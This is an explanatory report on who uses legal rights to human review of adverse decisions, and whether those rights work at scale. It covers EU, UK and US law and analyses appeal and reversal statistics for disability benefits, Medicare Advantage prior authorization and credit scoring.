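# Who Uses Rights to Human Review, and Whether Those Rights Work at Scale

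## What a right to human review promises, and how a request travels

A right to human review entitles someone who has received an unfavourable decision to have it reconsidered by a person with the power to change it. The decision may concern a loan, an insurance claim, a welfare benefit, a visa or a post on a social network. Appeals against officials are far older than computers. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 included a right aimed at decisions by software, which was modelled on French law, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). Legislators in the EU, Britain and several US states have since written their own versions, usually as a condition for letting software make the decision.

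An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces, removes or restricts something the person wanted. A *solely automated decision* is one that software makes without meaningful human involvement. A *review right* is any legal or contractual right to have a person reconsider a decision and, if necessary, change it.

### From refusal to correction

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a house in France, and the owner claims €4,000 on a policy that began on 1 June. The plumber has dated the invoice 05/06, meaning 5 June. The insurer's software is written for American dates, so it reads this as 6 May, before the cover started. It refuses the claim without any employee having looked at it.

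She can't challenge the refusal until she hears of it, and she can do little without knowing the reason. If the letter says "loss predates cover", she will probably find the mistake in a minute, but "not eligible under policy terms" gives her nothing specific to dispute. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law, the rules that govern decisions by government officials, as a model for how people should be told about decisions. Under those rules, a notice of decision comes with information about how to start a review. The person can also ask for a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasoning.

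In practice, people may not get the information they need to challenge a decision. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The company that designed EVAAS would not release its method, which it regarded as a trade secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the result without this information. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) also cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of US states that used algorithms and failed to tell people that a decision existed, explained it badly, or gave too little information about how to appeal.

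Even if the householder gets a usable letter, she still has to ask for a review, which means finding the right form and the invoice, and believing that somebody will read what she sends. Many people stop at this point. When Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, 245 had chosen not to appeal. Lyons and colleagues report that some did not know how and others expected no answer.

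If she asks, the insurer carries out a *first-level review*, meaning a review by the organisation that made the decision. European data protection law gives it a month to act, and two more if the request is complex. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, older guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, states the same limits. An employee who opens the scanned invoice will see the problem, but one whose screen shows only a field containing "6 May" may not, because the evidence of the error was lost before the file reached them. If the insurer simply runs the claim through the same software again, it will get the same refusal.

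If the insurer stands by its decision, she can try *independent review* by an ombudsman, tribunal or court, which involves a new form and a new deadline. These bodies have different powers. In Australia, a merits review looks at the facts, law and policy and can produce a new decision. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. It can order the original decision-maker to decide again but cannot substitute its own decision.

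If she wins at the first level, the insurer pays and the matter is over for her, but the date rule is still in the software and can affect the next invoice from early June. To get rid of it, the reviewer has to record why the refusal was wrong, somebody has to collect such records and spot the pattern, and somebody with authority over the software has to change it. Then the insurer has to go back through its old refusals, including those of customers who never complained. Marking a file "paid on appeal" doesn't start any of these steps. Quick settlement can even hinder them, because a company that pays every customer who threatens to go to the ombudsman treats those customers well but keeps the ombudsman from seeing the error.

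### Four rates, and the one nobody can read off

Suppose the same insurer refuses 1,000 claims in a year. One hundred customers ask for review. Reviewers look at all 100 cases and change 40 of the decisions.

The *uptake rate*, the share of adverse decisions for which people request review, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change wholly or partly in the person's favour, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The *reversed share*, the share of all adverse decisions that are reversed, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. It equals the uptake rate times the reversal rate (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04) if every request leads to a review. When some people withdraw or miss a deadline, multiplying the two rates overstates the reversed share. Some agencies publish figures that divide appeals by all decisions, including approvals, which makes uptake look lower.

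The *correction rate* is the share of wrong adverse decisions that review corrects. It is the most important measure of how well a review right works as a check on errors, but it can't be calculated from appeal figures alone, because they leave out how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. Even if reviewers never make a mistake, so that exactly 40 of the 100 challenged refusals were wrong, the correction rate depends entirely on how many of the other 900 were wrong.

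| Wrong refusals among the 900 unchallenged | All wrong refusals | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 80% |
| 360 | 400 | 10% |
| 900 | 940 | about 4% |

The insurer would publish identical appeal statistics in all four cases. In the row with 360, unchallenged refusals are assumed to be wrong exactly as often as challenged ones, so the correction rate equals the uptake rate. Real cases will usually differ from this because of a *selection effect*, a difference between the people or cases that reach review and those that do not. If customers with strong cases are the ones who complain, the true figure belongs above that row. If the refusals most likely to be wrong go to people who cannot face the paperwork, it belongs below. The 40% is therefore not proof that review catches the insurer's mistakes, or that 40% of all refusals are wrong, as its critics might claim.

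### The general laws in December 2026

The best-known review right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in its 2023 ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and supplies its own safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a right to contest the decision (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025). In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues (2023) argue that people cannot waive these guarantees by contract,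 so a clause in the householder's policy waiving human review would have no effect.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. It wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal the same way. Member states were less keen, and by March 2026 their first compromise draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But that draft was an early one. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and talks on a final text must wait for the European Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,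 expects Parliament's position in February. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies as it stands. If the ban is dropped, more decisions will be made without human involvement, and people will have to rely more on review afterwards.

Britain has already made that move through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most personal data, organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards; tighter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not meet that test. According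 to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March. It must also write a code of practice under regulations dated 12 May (Vaswani and Leiu, *Automated decision making*, 2026).

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms above a minimum size must let users complain, free of charge and for at least six months, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Users have this right whether a human moderator or an automated filter made the first decision.

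The United States has no general federal counterpart, and state laws differ. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI offered people an appeal against adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while debate over its substance continued, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to design such a right than as a guide to Colorado companies' current obligations. California's privacy regulations let people opt out of automated technology that replaces human judgment in significant decisions, but a business can generally avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling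 and have the decision re-evaluated if the data behind it were inaccurate, but does not expressly require a human to re-evaluate it.

### Sign-off beforehand, explanation afterwards

Review on request differs from human sign-off, where an employee approves each decision before it takes effect. Sign-off can remove the right to request review. If the French insurer has a clerk confirm every refusal, and the clerk's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22(3) no longer applies. The householder then loses her statutory right to human intervention, though she may still have an ordinary complaints procedure.

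*The European Union general data protection regulation* observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, raises a similar concern about migration and asylum systems, which often assist officials without replacing them. The ICO's impact assessment for its new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), puts the share of British businesses using automated decision-making in 2024 at 1%, and notes that many organisations class their systems as decision support instead. In finance, where such systems are common, only 2% of automated decision-making uses were fully autonomous.

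Legislators often combine the two devices. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 of the policies expressly included a right to human intervention after the fact. British law also has a hybrid, under which police forces may withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected doesn't have to request this review and may never know about it.

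An explanation is separate from a review. The householder could learn from an explanation that the software dated the loss 6 May, but that would not oblige anyone to pay her, and a reviewer could pay her without explaining anything. The GDPR mentions the right to an explanation of a particular automated decision in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, but not among the guarantees of Article 22(3). In practice, explanation and review belong together, because a person who does not know the reason for a refusal can hardly say what is wrong with it.

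### Justice for one person, oversight of the system

People defend review rights on two grounds. The first is that someone harmed by a decision deserves a hearing and a remedy. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about proposed AI ethics principles. The submissions disagreed about what being able to contest a decision means, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. The second ground is oversight, because challenges reveal errors and an organisation that expects to be challenged will take more care. Deirdre Mulligan and Daniel Kluttz treat contestability as a way of governing algorithmic systems, although they had in mind professionals who work with the software and can correct it, not the people it is used to judge.

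A right to human review can succeed on one ground and fail completely on the other. The insurer could answer every complaint correctly within a week and still leave the faulty date rule in place for ten years. It could also learn of the fault from a single complaint and fix it the same afternoon, without reopening any earlier refusals. Oversight would then have worked at an uptake rate of 0.1%, but the customers already turned away would get no help.

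Some faults will not show up in individual reviews, however good the reviewers are. Software might ask for extra documents twice as often when a claim comes from a poor district, and refuse the claim if they do not arrive. An honest reviewer would uphold each refusal because the documents are missing. Only someone who compared districts would see the unfairness. Lyons and colleagues note that in Australia, appeals provide redress for individuals, while bodies such as the Ombudsman can investigate systemic problems that single cases may not reveal. They suggest using audits to investigate such problems in algorithms.

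### The missing counts

There appears to be no published official count of requests made under GDPR Article 22(3), or under the British articles that replaced it, though a regulator may hold one. Public data on earlier stages of the process is also thin. The ICO found no reliable count of people affected by automated decisions in Britain, and said only that the number was "likely to be in the millions". Central government departments must list their algorithmic tools on a public register, but the entries typically omit how many cases each tool handles. In November 2025, an independent register listed at least 55 automated tools in British public authorities, ten of which made decisions about legal rights, entitlements or matters of similar weight. The ICO's assessment estimates that reading the guidance costs each organisation £111. It also lists handling people's requests as a cost, but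 gives no figure for it.

Academic work has not filled the gap. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, covers a study by Dexe and colleagues, who asked seven insurers that together hold 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market for meaningful information about how they set prices. Three gave no information about the basic workings of their pricing, and another three were late without a legitimate reason. The study gives some evidence of how organisations treat people who ask questions, but it did not test human review, because the researchers made their requests under Article 15, the GDPR's right of access to one's data.

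The gap exists because a request under Article 22(3) goes straight to the company or agency that made the decision, and the GDPR does not require that organisation to publish how many requests it receives or how they end. Content moderation is the main exception, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report complaints and reversals. For other decisions, the best evidence comes from older systems: benefit appeals, health insurance appeals, credit disputes and immigration tribunals. Many of these have published figures on large numbers of cases for years, and researchers have been able to study who appeals and what happens next.

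How well those figures apply to automated decisions depends on the stage of the request. They are probably a fair guide to whether people open the letter, understand it and find the energy to respond, since a refused claimant faces much the same paperwork whether a person or software refused the claim. But even at these stages, people often do not know that software made the decision, and may not realise that they have a right to human review.

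Findings about how tribunal reviewers behave are harder to apply to reviews under Article 22(3). A tribunal is independent and can hear a case afresh, whereas guidance on Article 22(3), as Lyons and colleagues describe it, suggests a review by the organisation that made the decision, with no set method. Tribunal reversal rates may therefore overstate how often internal reviews would reverse decisions. Reviewers can also check any reasons a caseworker wrote down for refusing a claim, but may have none to check when an opaque model made the decision.

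The biggest difference between officials and software may be the kind of errors they make. A tired official makes scattered mistakes, so a reversal in one case reveals little about the next, while software repeats the same mistake wherever the same input occurs. One successful complaint about 05/06 could in principle expose every refusal of that type, but only if someone at the insurer treats it as a fault in the software and looks for the other refusals it caused.

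## Counting requests and reversals in disability benefits and health cover

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. About 4 million people are entitled to it. People make the first decision on each claim. A health professional assesses the claimant, and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides whether to award PIP and how much to pay. PIP is a useful example because DWP tracks the same decisions from assessment to tribunal. Most agencies publish a separate total for each stage, which makes it hard to match one year's appeals to the refusals that led to them.

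A claimant who disagrees with the decision must first ask for a *mandatory reconsideration*, a first-level review by DWP. If still dissatisfied, they can appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP sometimes changes the decision in the claimant's favour after the appeal arrives but before the hearing, and its statisticians call such an appeal "lapsed". The figures below come from DWP's June release, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). They cover decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025 and what had happened to them by March 2026. Initial decisions concern new claims and people moving from an older disability benefit, while award reviews concern people who already receive PIP.

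| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant received or kept an award | 54% | 93% |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
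| Decisions overturned, out of those heard | 65% | 80% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, out of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

### Why 65% and 3% are both right

Out of every 1,000 initial decisions, 540 gave the claimant an award and 460 gave nothing. About 200 people asked for reconsideration, and DWP changed the decision for roughly 32 of them. About 70 people appealed. DWP conceded 13 of the appeals, and the tribunal overturned about 30 more decisions at a hearing. That was 65% of the decisions it heard, so it must have heard about 46. The remaining ten or so appeals ended without a hearing or were still waiting for one.

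Thirty is 65% of 46 and 3% of 1,000. In November 2026 Baroness Thomas of Winchester, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the government what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), that tribunals had overturned 3% of initial decisions between April 2021 and March 2026. The answer is correct for the question she asked, but neither the 3% nor the 65% is DWP's error rate.

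The 3% leaves out every decision that DWP changed itself. Adding the 32 changes at reconsideration and the 13 conceded appeals brings the total to about 75 in 1,000, more than twice the minister's figure. The total is slightly imprecise because someone who gained a little at reconsideration and then won more at the tribunal may be counted twice, and because DWP counts any change to an award at reconsideration. Even so, DWP made well over half of the changes itself, before a judge ruled.

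The denominator is a bigger problem because it includes the 540 people who received an award, many of whom had nothing to complain about. Dividing by the 460 refusals would raise the 3% to about 6.5%, and the share changed at any stage from about 7% to about 16%. But this overcorrects, because an award smaller than the claimant wanted can also be an adverse decision.

Award reviews show that people with awards do ask for reconsideration. About 180,000 people lost their PIP altogether in the reviews that DWP counts, but DWP registered 300,000 requests for reconsideration, so more than 100,000 requests must have come from people who still had an award. For initial decisions, the uptake rate is therefore between 20%, if every award was open to dispute, and 43%, if only refused claimants asked. The release doesn't give the number of people who got less than they claimed, which is needed to narrow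 that range.

### Concessions, missed deadlines and late appeals

Fewer people challenge award reviews, and tribunals overturn only 1% of all reviews, but DWP loses 80% of the appeals that reach a hearing. It also concedes 45% of appeals beforehand. If it concedes the appeals it expects to lose, the rest should be its stronger cases, which makes the 80% loss rate more striking. A plausible explanation is that these claimants had already qualified for PIP, so the tribunal starts with an earlier DWP decision in their favour.

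Concessions can change the share of decisions overturned at hearings without any change in the quality of first decisions. Suppose 100 people appeal and 70 of them have winning cases. If DWP concedes nothing, the tribunal overturns 70%. If DWP concedes 40 of the winning cases, the tribunal hears the other 60 and overturns 30, so the published rate falls to 50% even though the same 70 people win. DWP's readiness to concede has varied a lot. For initial decisions, the share of appeals that lapsed reached 37% in the financial year 2020–21 and had fallen to 17% by 2024–25. Comparing overturn rates across those years would therefore partly measure changes in how often DWP conceded.

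The reversal rate also depends on how reviewers handle a request. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence by phone or in writing. The share of reconsidered awards that it changed rose from 23% in January of that year to 39% in December. DWP links the rise to the new approach, though there was no control group. The rate fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and averaged 28% over the five years to April 2026.

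That 28% covers all reconsiderations, and it is well above the 16% for initial decisions in the table. Part of the gap comes from award reviews. Most of the rest must come from decisions that the table omits because DWP made them without a completed assessment, for instance when a claimant didn't return the form in time. DWP completed about 1.4 million reconsiderations in those five years and changed roughly 390,000 awards. The two columns of the table account for about a million of the reconsiderations, but for only half of the changes. The other 400,000 or so reconsiderations therefore succeeded much more often, probably in something close to half of cases. (The periods don't match exactly, so this is only an estimate.)

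Counts of review rights that start after the assessment miss PIP claims refused because of a missed deadline. These refusals deserve more attention because they are the part of PIP that most resembles a decision by software. They follow automatically from a fixed rule, without anyone considering the claimant's disability. They may also be easy to reverse if only the form is missing.

Finally, the figures for recent decisions are incomplete. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the benefits tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to deal with a case in April to June 2026. It received 46,000 appeals that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, and had about 129,000 open cases at the end of June, though officials suspect that this count is about 5,000 too high. Many people who received a decision in 2025 are still waiting for the tribunal. DWP reports that 2% of decisions from 2024–25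 have been overturned, but that share will probably rise as the tribunal decides more appeals.

In the same statistics, the PIP reversal rate at hearings was 67%, two percentage points above DWP's figure for initial decisions. The tribunal counts all hearings it finishes in a quarter, regardless of when the original decision was made, and doesn't separate initial claims from award reviews. For Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, the reversal rate was 45%.

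### The American disability system

Claims for US Social Security disability benefits can go through a longer series of reviews. A state agency makes the initial decision for the federal government, and a different examiner in that agency reconsiders it on request. The claimant can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the Appeals Council, and then sue in federal court. Examiners and judges make these decisions and use software mostly to handle the files.

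In the Social Security Administration's workload figures for the early 2020s, examiners approved a little under 40% of initial claims and about 15% at reconsideration. Administrative law judges approved roughly half of the claims before them. The Appeals Council awarded benefits itself in about 1% of cases, though it sent a larger share back for another hearing. Federal courts also rarely awarded benefits directly, but they returned more than half of the cases to the agency, so counting only awards greatly understates their effect.

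As with PIP, reconsideration inside the system changes few decisions and the first independent hearing changes many. Independence may explain some of this difference, but a hearing also lets claimants explain things in person and bring newer medical evidence, and those who get that far are a persistent minority. It isn't possible to tell from the rates how much each of these factors contributes.

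### Medicare Advantage, where the insurer reverses itself

In American health cover, the organisation that made the decision often reverses it. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In 2024 about 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which private insurers provide the cover. Almost all members need *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval in advance, for some expensive kinds of care. Doctors and hospitals submit requests for their patients, and either the patient or the provider can appeal a refusal. The appeal rate therefore depends partly on whether hospitals think an appeal is worth their staff's time.

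Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in whole or in part. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), in which the health policy research organisation KFF analysed data that insurers must send to the government.

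Insurers reversed 9.3% of denials (0.115 × 0.807), which is about 0.7% of all requests. If insurers cited the second figure, it would look even more reassuring than the British minister's. The denominator for denials is still better than the one for PIP, because it counts partial approvals, such as ten therapy sessions out of 14, as denials. The data exclude withdrawn requests and disputes over payment for care already received.

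An 80.7% reversal rate is high for first-level review, given that DWP changes 16% of initial PIP decisions at the equivalent stage. KFF suggests that the insurer may have been wrong to deny the request in the first place, or that the request may have lacked documents that the provider supplied on appeal. Both can happen in the same system, and they call for different remedies. Insurers may also give way sooner because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Since 2019 the share of denials that people appeal has risen from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the reversal rate has stayed above 80%.

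Insurers vary widely around these averages. People appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which is unusual because it runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Denial rates also vary widely, but they are hard to compare because some insurers require approval for far more services than others.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
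|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | about 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | about 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | about 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | about 36 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the third. UnitedHealth's denial rate is three times Elevance's, but members of the two companies' plans were about equally likely to have a request denied. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for more routine services and nearly always granting it. Denials per member are therefore a better starting point than the denial rate for judging a right to review.

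Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for only a few services. In 2022 it denied about 72,000 requests. People appealed 6.4% of the denials, and reviewers reversed the denial in 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of denials ended in a reversal. For medical equipment, people appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of their appeals. For non-emergency ambulance journeys, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. The rates clearly depend on the type of service, so the contrast with Medicare Advantage is weak evidence that private insurers review appeals more generously or deny requests more carelessly.

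### From 80.7% to 67%

A 2024 regulation requires insurers in several public programmes to post prior authorization figures on their websites, starting with figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these figures from the largest insurers and found that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 67% of denials on appeal, compared with 80.7% the year before.

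Most of that drop may be unrelated to how insurers behaved. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests, because insurers don't have to report appeals over urgent ones. It comes from six large insurers whose postings cover 69% of Medicare Advantage members. The government has also said that insurers should combine all levels of appeal in this figure, including reviews by outside bodies. If outside reviewers uphold most of the denials that reach them, including their decisions will lower the rate.

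Weighting could matter even more. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One decides 900 appeals and reverses 90%, and the other decides 100 and reverses 40%. Pooling the appeals gives 850 reversals out of 1,000, or 85%. Averaging by membership gives 65%. Like the second insurer, Kaiser reversed 40% of appealed standard denials in 2025. Its members appealed very few denials in 2024, so it counts for much more in a membership average than in a pool of appeals. Nobody can calculate how much of the drop this explains without the number of appeals at each insurer.

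The same postings give the first comparable figures for two other markets. Insurers that run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, denied 14% of standard requests and reversed 47% of the denials that people appealed. In the federal marketplace, where people buy individual policies under the Affordable Care Act, insurers denied 18% and reversed 43%. Neither market has Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review, which the health department's inspector general has suggested may help explain their lower reversal rates. But the markets also differ in their members and mix of services, and one company can behave quite differently across markets. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, where no other insurer in the analysis exceeded 48%.

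None of these postings shows an uptake rate. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. In July 2026 the government told insurers it expects them to include the underlying counts in future, and it has proposed making this compulsory.

### One month of nursing-facility requests

Averages across all kinds of care can also hide serious problems in one service. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's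 *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

The insurers denied 12% of the requests, with rates at individual companies from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's Payer Issues. At that rate, appealing is almost like submitting a second application that the insurer will approve. Yet across all the insurers, 82% of denials were never appealed, so only 17% of all denials were reversed.

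HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and said the reversals raised concerns about denials that nobody appealed. The 95% reversal rate strongly supports the first conclusion, even if missing paperwork explains many of the denials. But appealed denials may differ from unappealed ones, so the figures can't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

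The companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered the same 19 insurers and the same month, but examined two kinds of more intensive care after a hospital stay. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%. A patient's chance of winning an appeal could therefore vary widely with the kind of care the doctor had requested, and an insurer's overall reversal rate would have been a poor guide to it.

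The inspector general also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for this level of care when the patient already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for other patients. The summary figures don't include a separate appeal rate for nursing home residents, so they can't be used to tell whether the patients who most often needed the right to review used it.

### What is known about the software

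One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all the nursing-facility requests. It belongs to UnitedHealth's parent group but also works for other insurers. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, so it must have issued nearly 60% of all the denials. When patients or providers appealed those denials, the insurers reversed 97% of them.

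NaviHealth uses an algorithm to determine authorizations and the length of stays, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge has an interest in the dispute because it represents non-profit organisations that care for older people, including nursing facilities that lose money when insurers deny admission. It also doesn't say how much a human reviewer contributed to each denial. The algorithm might refuse requests outright, or it might predict a length of stay for a nurse to consider, though the nurse may follow the prediction nearly every time.

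The inspector general's 97% is the share of naviHealth's appealed denials that insurers reversed, so it doesn't measure the error rate of naviHealth's algorithm. The figures also don't distinguish denials that software recommended from those that staff reached alone, and they suggest that reversals were nearly as common elsewhere. If people appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as the others, a 97% rate for naviHealth and 95% overall imply that insurers reversed roughly 92% of the appealed denials that didn't involve naviHealth. Software may have contributed to those denials as well, but naviHealth's algorithm can't be the main reason insurers reverse nursing-facility denials so often.

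There is even less evidence for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF found that the median insurer response to a standard request took about a day in 2025, and attributed this at least partly to electronic systems and artificial intelligence. The government's data do not record whether these programs only approve simple requests and leave every denial to a doctor, or also draft denials. Either could produce a fast answer. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report, for certain requests, how many they approved or denied with the help of such technology. If insurers also had to report appeals of those decisions separately, researchers could begin to compare reversal rates for denials made with and without software.

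## Counting disputes and reversals in credit

A refused loan usually depends on the work of two or more companies, unlike a refused benefit claim, which has one decision behind it. A credit bureau, such as Equifax in the United States or SCHUFA in Germany, keeps a file on how each person has repaid past debts. The bureau or another firm uses software to turn the file into a score, a number predicting how likely the person is to repay. The lender then decides. Software often makes the decision alone for credit cards and small loans, while staff are more involved in mortgages and business loans. The borrower can dispute the data, the score or the refusal, and has different rights over each.

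| What the borrower disputes | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the credit file | An investigation, then correction or deletion | Correction under the GDPR |
| The score | Sight of the score and the main factors behind it | Human intervention, if lenders rely heavily on the score |
| The lender's refusal | Reasons, but no general right to reconsideration | Explanation and review, if the assessment involved automated processing |

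Correcting an error in a credit file often does not change the lender's decision. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone who scores below 660. An applicant scores 610, partly because her file wrongly shows a late card payment. The bureau deletes the entry and her score rises to 645, which is still too low. If it had risen to 670, the lender might still have refused her because her debts were too large for her income. Even if the late payment was the only obstacle, she has to apply again because the lender has already closed her application.

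For a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, researchers helped 1,001 people check their files at the three national credit bureaus. About 26% of them disputed something, 21% got at least one correction, 13% had a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk band, where lenders typically charge less. So about three-quarters of the people who got a correction stayed in the same band. The study didn't track whether any lender reversed an earlier refusal.

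### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

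Software calculated the score, so the open question was whether a score counts as a decision with significant effects under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

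This kind of scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The court said that if the exception is a national law, that law must include a right to human intervention, which the GDPR already requires when the exception is a contract or consent.

This gives the borrower a human reviewer at the bureau, who can check the data and have the score recalculated but can't grant the loan. The right also depends on how lenders use the score. If a bank gives the score modest weight beside its own information and often lends to people with low scores, calculating the score may not count as a decision. Applicants can't tell whether this is the case. No one appears to have published a count of people who have asked a bureau to review a score since the ruling.

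### A new right to review the refusal

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives consumers a right to human intervention from the lender when their creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing" (Article 18(8)). Under this right, consumers can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

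The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. It still applies when a person signs off on the decision, as long as software helped with the assessment. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the consumer, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that there is a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Refused borrowers should therefore learn of the right when they need it, unlike many of the people in the earlier examples.

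Article 18 doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a different employee to carry it out. The lender may provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy. Reversals will have to come from corrected data, new evidence or a different judgment of the same evidence.

The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, mainly to agreements made from that date. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reports that they cover credit of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages but including many "buy now, pay later" offers that were previously exempt. These small instalment loans could produce many automated refusals that few people contest, since a shopper refused credit for a €60 purchase can pay another way.

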